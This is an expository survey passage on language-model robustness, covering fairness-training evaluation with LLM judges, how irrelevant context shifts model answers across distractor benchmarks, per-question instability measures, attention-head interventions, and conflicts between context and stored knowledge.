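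Every trained model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, was less biased than the starting model on BBQ's ambiguous questions, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed the problem.

In another experiment, Demir and colleagues trained on invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts together but applied Reward Symmetrization or the transformed objective only to the invariant pairs. The judges' scores for dependent pairs stayed near their starting level, whereas they fell under ordinary GRPO. However, the DiscrimEval gap grew as much as it did without the added objectives. The model trained with the transformed objective also answered fewer questions correctly when different treatment was the right answer.

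### Judges and labels

Three language models judge the open-ended answers. Each rates an answer from 0 to 4 on whether its substance would stay the same if the attribute were swapped, whether it assumes the same abilities regardless of the attribute, whether its tone is neutral, and whether it avoids unrequested demographic comments. Demir and colleagues take the median of the judges' average ratings and convert it to a 100-point scale.

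A judge sees only one prompt and one answer, so it has to infer how the model would have answered the other version of the prompt. It can recognize a stereotype, but it may miss a difference that is visible only when the two answers are compared, such as advice that is equally polite but less thorough for one group.

All three judges gave the same rating 81% of the time when they rated the starting model's answers to invariant pairs. Chance could produce much of this agreement, because most ratings were near the top. Two judges who each gave 90% of answers the top rating at random would agree at least 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.26. Averaging over many answers reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not of a bias that the judges share. Demir and colleagues report agreement only for the starting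 model, not for the trained models that the judges had to rank.

The labels determine which differences count as faults. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent. It notes that much of the models' power comes from inferring facts about users, and calls for invariance only on some sets of prompts. Demir and colleagues wrote a labeling policy with domain experts, and GPT-5.6 Sol applied it to the pairs. The policy treats positively framed requests as invariant by default. A dependent label must name the specific content that should differ, which makes the pair an asymmetric counterfactual.

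Reasonable people could label some pairs differently. A Black user might welcome a list of Black-led financial institutions, but that list counts as a fault under the invariant label. Demir and colleagues call such judgments contestable and plan to release the prompt pairs without the scoring rubrics. But their main comparison does not depend entirely on how the pairs are labeled. On the agnostic pairs, the models trained with the added objectives scored higher than the ordinary GRPO model under both the invariant and the dependent rubric.

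## How much does irrelevant context still change language models' answers?

Irrelevant context now barely changes the average accuracy of the strongest language models, but it still changes their answers to some questions. Models in ordinary use receive a lot of such context. A coding agent, for example, may read thousands of lines of logs before making a small edit.

### Inserting text instead of changing an attribute

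Let q be a question, c a piece of context placed before it, and A the correct answer. The context is irrelevant to the question if

P(A = a | q, c) = P(A = a | q)

for every possible answer a. Let Y be the model's answer. The model is *insertion-invariant* for this question and context if

P(Y = a | q, c) = P(Y = a | q)

for every a. An arithmetic problem has one correct answer, so c is irrelevant whenever it leaves that answer unchanged. The probabilities matter for questions such as which of two diseases a patient has, where a paragraph can shift the odds without settling the matter.

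Adding irrelevant text to a prompt leaves the question unchanged, so the tester has both inputs exactly and needs no causal model. By contrast, changing the cuisine in a restaurant review requires guessing what the writer would have written about another meal. The prompt without the added text also serves as a clean baseline, whereas a patient's gender has no such baseline. The tester can still be wrong about whether the added text is irrelevant. The added text also makes the prompt longer, so to test whether a distractor's content matters, the tester has to compare it with filler of the same length.

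### Irrelevant by construction or by judgment

Some insertions are irrelevant by construction. Random letters carry no information about ordinary questions, and a program can add quantities to a math problem that the solution never uses. For a deterministic model, testing every insertion on a list of these gives the same kind of proof as running the model on every text in a swap set.

With natural text, someone has to judge from the meaning whether a sentence is relevant to a question, and shared words are a poor guide. "The Bundestag meets in Berlin" is evidence about the answer to "What is Germany's capital?", although the two have no important word in common. "The capital of France is Paris" repeats the word "capital" but isn't evidence about the answer.

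Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, sort contexts into five classes. They illustrate them with the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and the change in the model's score for "Berlin":

| Class | Context | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | A sentence that names Berlin as Germany's capital | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (here, contrary to fact) | A sentence that names Munich instead | −2.6 |
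| Related | A sentence that names Paris as France's capital | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

The model converts these scores into probabilities. A drop of 1.1 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third, relative to any word whose score stays the same.

Under the definition above, the sentence about France is irrelevant too, yet it helps. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) explains a similar case. Llama 3.1 8B's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia came first, they included "Spanish". The added sentence contains no evidence about Argentina, but it makes clearer what kind of answer is expected. An exactly insertion-invariant model could not benefit from such a sentence, so tests of invariance should use questions that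 are clear on their own.

The sentence about Munich is harder to classify. It is false, so it does not change the correct answer, but a reader who didn't know the answer would reasonably treat it as evidence. Whether it counts as irrelevant depends on how much background knowledge the probabilities in the definition assume.

### Distracting sentences, 2017 to 2025

Early tests used distractors that closely resembled an answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested models on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. To make each distractor, their program changed some words in the question, invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a sentence, which crowdworkers then corrected. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a model correctly answered "John Elway". After the researchers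 added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

Across sixteen models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the test used the most harmful of up to five distractor sentences for each question, and to 46.6 when it used one chosen at random. A score of 100 means that every word of every answer matches. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random sentence, so the distractors rarely misled them. Jia and Liang point out that the models erred by treating the added sentence as relevant despite the few different words that made it irrelevant, not by being too sensitive to a trivial change.

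Math problems make it easier to check that an added sentence leaves the correct answer unchanged. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence, such as a statement of somebody's shoe size, to each of 100 grade-school problems. They varied the topic, names and numbers in these sentences to create a benchmark of 58,052 problems, called GSM-IC. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, writing out its reasoning, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. It solved 63.1% of the altered problems when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic and 80.7% when it was on another topic.

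The model solved only 6% of the original problems with every distractor tried. This figure depends heavily on the number of distractors, which averaged about 40 per problem in the sample. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time. The 95.0% baseline is probably a little high, because the researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved.

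Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested models on math word problems with added clauses that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, and lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 92.7% to 77.4%.

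Some of the clauses are arguably relevant. In one problem, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The donation doesn't affect the official answer, but a reader could reasonably think the question is about the food that remains.

Mirzadeh and colleagues took their results as a sign that language models cannot reason genuinely. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main part of the benchmark, which changes only names and numbers, and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for 8 of 20 open-weight models. They did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had caused much larger drops in accuracy in the original study. Those drops show that the models were not insertion-invariant, which is a narrower conclusion than that they cannot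 reason.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark whose distractors are irrelevant by construction. A program draws a graph with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it, and finds the steps that lead to the answer. It then adds quantities that no step uses and turns the whole graph into sentences. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Step accuracy gives credit only if every equation in the solution is right. Accuracy on final answers also fell but stayed relatively high.

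### Newer models on tests with distractors

Irrelevant context affects the strongest models of 2026 less. *QMFOL* (2026) adds irrelevant rules to logic problems, which lowered accuracy less for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 than for the other models. The rules' content caused the drop, rather than the extra length. For Qwen3-32B, the least robust model, 600 tokens of filler lowered accuracy only from 76.74% to 75.69%.

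*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) found most frontier models largely resilient to changes in the text of competition math problems, but these changes reformatted the problems instead of adding to them. In another experiment, models solved several unrelated problems in a row, so the earlier problems were irrelevant context for the later ones. Open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters were less accurate on the later problems.

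Distractors still make smaller models much less accurate. On the Bengali math problems in *DAGGER* (2026), they lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points, and these models used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. In *Context Is Not Comprehension*, Pan and Williams (2025) report a larger drop for a stronger model. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all of their nested calculations, but only 55.3% after they turned each into a 10,000-token story. The stories also reword the calculations and hide the intermediate results, so irrelevant text may explain only part of that drop.

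### Changes that cancel out

Average accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. To find such changes, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured accuracy on each question separately in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They generated ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each from made-up words with almost no meaning, such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk", and placed them before questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard open-ended questions, and SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers.

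Eight models answered each question 20 times without context and twice with each of the ten contexts. Six of them answered without reasoning first. The other two have no option to turn reasoning off, so they ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

For question i, let Δᵢ be the model's probability of a correct answer with context, averaged over the ten contexts, minus its probability without context. With N questions, the three measures are:

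- average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ
- instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|
- worst-tail degradation = the average loss among the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ

Take four invented questions:

| Question | Correct without context | Correct with context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | −60 |
| B | 20% | 70% | +50 |
| C | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| D | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 0 |

The average change is zero, but instability is (60 + 50 + 10 + 0)/4 = 30 points. The worst 10% of four questions rounds up to one question, so worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

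A model can have zero instability and still lack insertion invariance. Suppose it answers a question correctly half the time without context, always with five of the ten contexts, and never with the other five. Then Δᵢ is zero, even though every context changes how often the model answers correctly. Δᵢ also stays the same when a context replaces one wrong answer with another.

### Subtracting the noise

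Instability and worst-tail degradation would be positive even if the context did nothing, because the models sample their answers. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without context. On one question, it might get 12 of 20 tries right without context and 8 of 20 with it, an apparent loss of 20 points. Over many questions, chance alone would produce an instability of about 13 points and a worst-tail degradation of about 28.

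Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise from the answers without context. For each question, they draw one imitation "no context" set and ten imitation "context" sets from the same 20 answers, then calculate both measures. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the average result from the observed value. GPT-5.5's observed instability on GPQA was 9.5 points and the estimated noise was 4.6 points, leaving 4.9 points.

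This correction tends to remove too much. If a question has a true change of 60 points, sampling noise is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it, so nothing should be subtracted. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the corrected instability is 1.2 points and average accuracy changes by 2.1 points, but true instability can't be smaller than the true change in average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also selected the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the loss with the other half. This gave a higher worst-tail degradation in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

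### Which answers changed

The table gives each model's largest value on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points and after the noise correction for the last two columns:

| Model | Average change, up or down | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
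| Grok 4.20 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy was as steady as GPT-5.5's, but its degradation in the worst cases was nearly twice as large. Gemini's GPQA score rose 8.5 points when meaningless text was added.

Adding irrelevant context changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in a Champions League group, but it named Napoli when made-up words came before the question. When asked which vowel in a list lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z without the added context and correctly chose E with it.

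The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73, so noise does not explain the difference between models. Developers therefore cannot use one model's failures to predict another's. Ambiguous wording did not predict the changes either. A model's uncertainty without context weakly predicted the size of a change (a correlation of 0.21), but not whether the change would help or hurt.

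### Context type, length and reasoning

In addition to made-up words, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 random real tokens, webpages, and earlier conversation turns with unrelated questions from the same benchmark. All of these made its answers less stable, and the unrelated questions had the largest effect. The different types of context affected partly the same test questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 between the changes they caused on MMLU-Pro. A webpage may contain relevant information by chance, so these results isolate the effect of irrelevant context less well than those from made-up words.

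Ten tokens of irrelevant context were enough to change some answers. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's leveled off after 100. Short and long contexts affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 and 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08, so testing with a short distractor does little to predict which answers a long one will change.

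Irrelevant context affects models considerably less when they reason before answering. When GPT-5.4 used low reasoning effort instead of none, both measures fell sharply, nearly to GPT-5.5's level. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the problem for people who use these models with reasoning turned on. Raising effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further for either model. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, but asking it to think step by step lowered its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro. On SimpleQA it fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning does little to help a model retrieve a fact it has failed to produce.

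Long contexts may weaken this protection. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed Shakespeare's plays before problems and reports that irrelevant context makes models reason more briefly. Data from Zhang and colleagues are mixed. When they added context at high effort, gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning shrank from 2,041 to 1,631 tokens, while GPT-5.4's grew from 486 to 536.

Training that improves a model's answers can also make them less stable. Over the final stages of training, Gemma 4 12B's accuracy on the older MMLU benchmark rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. The test used 1,000-token contexts and read the answer probabilities directly, avoiding sampling noise.

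### Irrelevant text next to an image

In some models, irrelevant text pushes answers in a consistent direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four small, older models on yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated Wikipedia passage. On the MME benchmark, adding the passage raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by only 0.1 points but flipped 9.0% of its answers. The share of "yes" answers fell by 7.9 points, so about 8.5% of the answers changed from "yes" to "no" and only about 0.5% changed from "no" to "yes".

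Let m₀ be the model's log-odds of "yes" without the passage. With the passage, a straight line fitted LLaVA's log-odds on MME well:

m = 0.54 × m₀ − 1.08.

This is positive only if m₀ is above 2, so the model had to be at least 88% confident in "yes" to keep that answer. A "yes" with log-odds of 1.5 falls to −0.27 and becomes a "no".

Introducing the passage as a caption "possibly related to the image" raised the flip rate of Qwen2-VL-7B on MME from 4.3% to 42.0%. The correct answers did not change, but the prompt now wrongly suggested that the passage was evidence.

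Reasoning did not protect models against distracting content in the image itself. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), a Qwen2.5-VL model without reasoning training scored 92.1% on a measure of how well models maintain their performance despite such distractions, while reasoning models from the same family scored 84.4% to 90.3%.

### How much an average can hide

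If the context really is irrelevant, a change in average accuracy too large to be chance shows that the model is not invariant to insertion. An unchanged average is compatible with a wide range of instability, just as equal shares of positive labels were for the exclamation-mark classifier. With 90% accuracy in both conditions, instability can be from 0 to 20 points, and with 50% accuracy it can be from 0 to 100.

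GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 80.2% to 80.5% with the made-up words. Those figures are compatible with any instability from 0.3 to 39.3 points, and it took a question-by-question comparison to show that it was about 2.4. Few answers can have changed if average accuracy is close to 100% in both conditions, but many can have changed if it is close to 0%, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

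Average accuracy is enough for someone who cares only about the total number of errors over many questions, but not for the developer of an agent that might delete a file because of one wrong answer, since correct answers to other questions would not restore the file.

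## Can a model ignore irrelevant context and still use relevant context?

Language models can do both to some extent, but a change that makes a model better at ignoring irrelevant context can also make it miss relevant context. In small models, blocking about ten internal components from reading the context recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text and preserved most of the benefit of helpful text. But the components did not distinguish irrelevant text from helpful text, and when both were present, blocking the components sometimes made performance worse.

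### Why invariance has to be conditional

Suppose a model were insertion-invariant for every question and every context. We ask it for the total on an invoice, once after showing it an invoice for 40 euros and once after showing it one for 70 euros. Its answer probabilities must then be the same with either invoice as with none. The probabilities of "40" and "70" cannot add up to more than 1, so the model's average accuracy on the two prompts is at most 50%. With 100 invoices for different amounts, its average accuracy is at most 1%.

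The requirement should therefore apply only to irrelevant context. A model that ignores all context still meets it, so a useful definition also has to require the model to use relevant context. Let A again be the correct answer to question q, and Y the model's answer. One condition on every context c then covers both requirements:

P(Y = a | q, c) = P(A = a | q, c) for every a and every c.

When c is irrelevant, the right side equals P(A = a | q), so adding c cannot change the model's answer. But to meet this condition, a model has to work out exactly what each prompt implies about the answer, which is the whole task. Deciding what is irrelevant is part of answering the question, so we cannot always do it beforehand.

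Relevance can also depend on what else is in the prompt. Someone who doesn't know Ben learns almost nothing about the date of a meeting from "The meeting is the day after Ben's birthday" alone, or from "Ben's birthday is May 4" alone, but can work out from the two together that the meeting is on May 5.

### Two error rates

A test therefore needs two error rates. *Undue influence* is the share of prompts with irrelevant context where the context changes the model's answer. *Missed use* is the share of prompts with relevant context where the model fails to give the answer the context supports.

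Of three hypothetical models, one always ignores the context, one always answers from it, and one classifies context as relevant or irrelevant with 90% accuracy. Without relevant context, each model can answer 30% of the questions that the context would answer. The third model misses an answer only if it wrongly classifies the context as irrelevant (10%) and can't answer without it (70%), so its missed use is 7%.

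| Model | Undue influence | Missed use | Total errors if half the contexts are relevant | Total errors if one in ten is relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignores context | 0% | 70% | 35% | 7% |
| Always trusts context | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Selects | 10% | 7% | 8.5% | 9.7% |

The model that never uses its context does best in the last column because relevant context is so rare there. It would always rank first on a test that used only irrelevant passages.

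### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

Edits to a text can expose the same two faults. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, call a model over-sensitive if it reacts to edits that preserve the meaning, and over-stable if it does not react to small edits that change the meaning. They trained dialogue models on both kinds of edit, which also improved their results on ordinary inputs.

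Training on only one kind of change, relevant or irrelevant, can make a model handle the other kind worse. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT on MNLI's sentence pairs using SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms and also produces robustness certificates. They then attacked the classifier with synonyms and antonyms. A synonym attack succeeds if it changes the predicted label, and an antonym attack succeeds if the label stays the same after one word is replaced with its opposite. They used the antonym attack only on pairs where such a swap would probably change the correct label.

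| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Synonym training teaches the classifier to give similar texts the same label, but the similarity measure does not always reflect meaning. A sentence about "employers" may score as closer to one about an "employee" than to a true paraphrase. The balanced method pulls the classifier's internal vector for a text toward the vectors for its synonym versions and away from those for its antonym versions. It reduced both faults but protected against synonym attacks much less well than SAFER did.

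Large language models have both faults as well. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that every model it tested was still sensitive to changes in the form of a prompt. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested for over-stability by giving six leading models of the time edited versions of 50 programming problems from the website LeetCode. When changing a single quantifier altered what the program should do, only 54% of the solutions reflected the change. With 90% of the prompt deleted, 85% of the solutions still passed the original tests. The models had probably seen these public problems in training and could reproduce a familiar solution without using the details of the prompt, so over-stability may be less common on new problems.

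### How words in the context become likelier

*Contextual entrainment* is a language model's tendency to give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in its context. *Llama See, Llama Do* introduced the term and reported the effect even for single random words. A word's probability often rose 10 to 100 times, but it usually started between 0.001% and 0.1%, so the word rarely became the most likely answer.

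The effect matters more when the context contains a plausible answer. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true but irrelevant, and it makes "Tokyo" more likely, which weakens the model's preference for "Beijing".

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment in older models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models resisted false statements better but copied random words more. False statements such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the score of the false answer by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A random word raised its own score by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. False statements had the stronger effect even in the largest model.

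*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured how much more likely newer models are to repeat a whole sentence once it appears in their context. Among models with up to 72 billion parameters, this effect shrank with model size for true sentences but grew slightly for false ones. These results don't necessarily conflict with the single-word findings, because models may treat whole sentences and single words differently.

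Several groups have traced entrainment to particular attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head mixes information from that position and earlier ones and adds the result to the model's internal vector there. The mixing weights, called attention, add up to 1. Switching a head off means replacing its output with zero.

Liu and Chu switched off 2% to 4% of the attention heads in six models, which roughly halved entrainment. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points on questions that followed a distracting sentence and fell by 2.3 points on questions without context. But the context they used never contained the correct answer, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail to use relevant context.

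Zheng and Shi switched off 80 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, chosen for their effect across 19 kinds of fact. On prompts where the irrelevant sentence had weakened the preference for the right answer, this restored 146% of the loss on average, so the model preferred answers like "Beijing" to "Tokyo" even more strongly than it did without the sentence mentioning Tokyo. Switching off these heads helps when the model would otherwise copy a wrong word, but it could hurt when the context supplies the right answer. It did not notably reduce performance on simple tasks that depend on examples in the prompt, such as translation and spelling correction. Zheng and Shi leave tests with retrieved documents to future work.

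### Why "Berlin" loses support

Entrainment explains why a distracting word becomes more likely, but not why the correct answer's score falls. The sentence "Computers are useful" names no other capital, yet it lowers the score of "Berlin" as the next word after "The capital of Germany is". Kukreja and colleagues, whose five classes of context include this example, looked for the cause in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and in the smaller GPT-2 XL. The effect grew with the length of the irrelevant text up to about 50 tokens and then leveled off.

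They followed the information through the model step by step:

1. Early in the computation, the model adds associated facts to its representation of "Germany". The irrelevant sentence leaves these almost unchanged, but the model adds associations to "Computers" too.
2. Some heads copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
3. Other heads look for an answer of the right type. They give about 1% of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% for the correct answer in a helpful sentence.

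These heads mostly avoid the irrelevant text, so the damage must also come from elsewhere. To find the source, Kukreja and colleagues ran each model with and without the irrelevant text. In the run with the text, they replaced the outputs of all the attention heads in the middle third of the layers, at the last position, with the outputs from the run without it. In four of the five models, this restored 41% to 90% of the score that the correct answer had lost. The same replacement with helpful context removed 45% to 87% of the benefit.

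Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. A short irrelevant sentence raised its score for the correct answer. The replacement had no clear effect with longer text and removed only 33% of the benefit of helpful context. In any case, the replacement has little practical use, because anyone who can run the model on the clean question can use that answer.

### Finding the heads that do the damage

To find a more selective target, Kukreja and colleagues gave every head an intrusion score:

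intrusion score = average of (attention to the irrelevant text × drop in the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's score).

A rise in the contribution counts as a drop of zero. For example, suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to "Computers are useful", and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The drop is 0.4, so the head's score on this prompt is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A head that attends to the sentence but doesn't contribute less to "Berlin" scores zero.

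The researchers also ranked heads by how well they retrieve an answer from helpful context, and removed the best retrievers from the list. This left about ten heads per model, or roughly 1% of the total.

The correct answer, "Berlin", loses support mainly because these heads pass on less from the question. What they take from the irrelevant text promotes words related to computers but barely affects "Berlin" directly.

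Kukreja and colleagues left the heads on but stopped them, at the last position, from reading the context. Each head's attention must add up to 1, so the head then gives more weight to the rest of the prompt. If a head had given 20% of its attention to the context, everything else it reads now counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much. The change therefore removes the distracting contribution and also strengthens the one from the question.

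They chose the heads using simple factual questions, then applied the same block to four other tasks. It recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, ranging from 48.5% to 63.3% across tasks. This figure measures accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the 41% to 90% above, which measures the correct answer's score. Recovery was uneven. Eight irrelevant paragraphs reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of questions about Wikipedia from 68% to 18%, and the block raised it to 47%. With four paragraphs, accuracy fell to 44% and the block had no effect. For medical questions, the main result is a 63% recovery, but an appendix that weights all the affected conditions equally gives 45%.

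When the only context was helpful, blocking a larger set of 20 such heads lowered the probability of the correct answer by at most 2.4% of its value. Blocking a similar number of retrieval heads lowered it by 7% to 17%.

However, the block applies to everything that someone has marked as context, whether or not it is relevant. When a prompt contained both helpful and irrelevant text, as real prompts often do, blocking all of it lowered the probability of the correct answer in three of the five models. The models in the main comparison are also small, so the result may not hold for the strongest current ones.

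In Llama 3.1 8B, none of the 20 heads with the highest intrusion scores is among the 36 that *Llama See, Llama Do* linked to entrainment, specifically the copying of capital cities. But two random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence that the model uses different heads for the two functions.

### Do other remedies reduce both errors?

Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, compared seven methods for improving how models use context, testing them on 11 models from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. For relevant passages, they measured the share of answers that matched the passage. The remaining answers show how often a model failed to use it, though an answer that matches a false passage also counts as a success. For irrelevant passages, they measured the share of answers that matched the model's answer without the passage. The remaining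 answers are those the passage changed.

Most of the remedies did not work well on every type of passage, partly because some are designed to make a model follow its context and others to make it ignore it. Many also performed better on simple artificial facts than on realistic questions, so published results may overstate how well a remedy works with retrieved documents.

According to *CUB*, by Hagström and colleagues, Yoran and others found that fine-tuning a model on distracting passages makes it more robust to them. But if every training passage were a distractor, the model could succeed by ignoring all context. *CUB* therefore fine-tunes on a mix of relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and empty contexts. With this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched an unmodified 32-billion-parameter one on questions about Wikipedia passages.

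**Filtering retrieved text.** *Llama See, Llama Do* reports that Yoran and colleagues also proposed removing irrelevant passages with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Irrelevant passages that this filter misses can still distract the model answering the question, and that model can't use relevant passages the filter removes. If a question needs two passages and the filter keeps each with an independent probability of 90%, it keeps both only 81% of the time.

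Some relevant passages are especially hard to recognize. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes "complementary" context, which gives the answer only when combined with what the model already knows. For example, a model can use "Anna spent the week in Osaka" to work out which currency she needed, although the sentence doesn't mention money. A filter that keeps only passages containing an answer would remove this sentence.

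**Rewriting the prompt first.** A model can restate the prompt without its irrelevant parts and then answer the shorter version. Because it reads the whole prompt together, it can keep both sentences about Ben's birthday. But an over-stable model might restate an altered programming problem as the familiar one, removing the change before the answering step. One remedy in *CUB* is safer here because it doesn't rewrite the prompt. One copy of the model judges whether the passage is relevant, another checks whether the answer is faithful to it, and the model then corrects itself. The extra steps add computation to each answer.

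Even a little reasoning greatly reduced the effect of meaningless text on GPT-5.4. The types of error suggest this is because written steps help prevent calculation errors. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the new mistakes that GPT-5.4 made after reading such text, and 62% of those on the MMLU-Pro exam were calculation errors. On short factual questions, 96% were false facts, which reasoning does less to prevent. Reasoning also didn't help models use relevant context in Ismailov and Asanova's programming test, where the reasoning versions reacted to the changed quantifier less often than the ordinary versions did.

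### When the context contradicts what the model learned

Relevant context can be false. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London. The model's answer can then follow either the prompt or what the model learned in training.

How models choose varies greatly between benchmarks. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) counted both kinds of answer on four of them. It then steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, in one direction to favor stored knowledge and in the other to favor the prompt:

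| Benchmark | Stored answer, normally | Stored answer, after steering toward it | Prompt's answer, normally | Prompt's answer, after steering toward it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9% | 86.5% | 81.7% | 96.5% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% | 73.5% | 27.4% | 44.5% |
| MemoTrap | 67.1% | 84.1% | 29.7% | 57.0% |
| CounterFact | 36.0% | 54.4% | 60.8% | 64.1% |

A single benchmark therefore cannot show whether a model generally relies on its context. In the steering experiments, a vector derived from irrelevant context still raised the share of stored answers on ParaConflict to 74.0%, and it pointed in a similar direction to the vector derived from contradictory context. Steering a model to ignore irrelevant context may therefore also make it ignore corrections, which would lower one error rate while raising the other.

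Individual heads are not a dependable way to control the choice either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites earlier research that found that heads favoring the context and heads favoring stored knowledge can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

Which source *should* prevail depends partly on the task. If a user asks what a novel gives as the capital of Germany, the novel's answer is correct even if it is Munich. If the user wants the real capital, it depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose the model's stored answer is right with probability m, the context is right with probability π, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right. Then

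probability that the context is right = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + m(1 − π)).

If the model knows a fact well (m = 0.9), an ordinary webpage (π = 0.7) that contradicts the model has only a 21% chance of being right, while an official record (π = 0.99) has a 92% chance. If the fact may have changed since training, so that m is only 0.5, the webpage's chance rises to 70%.

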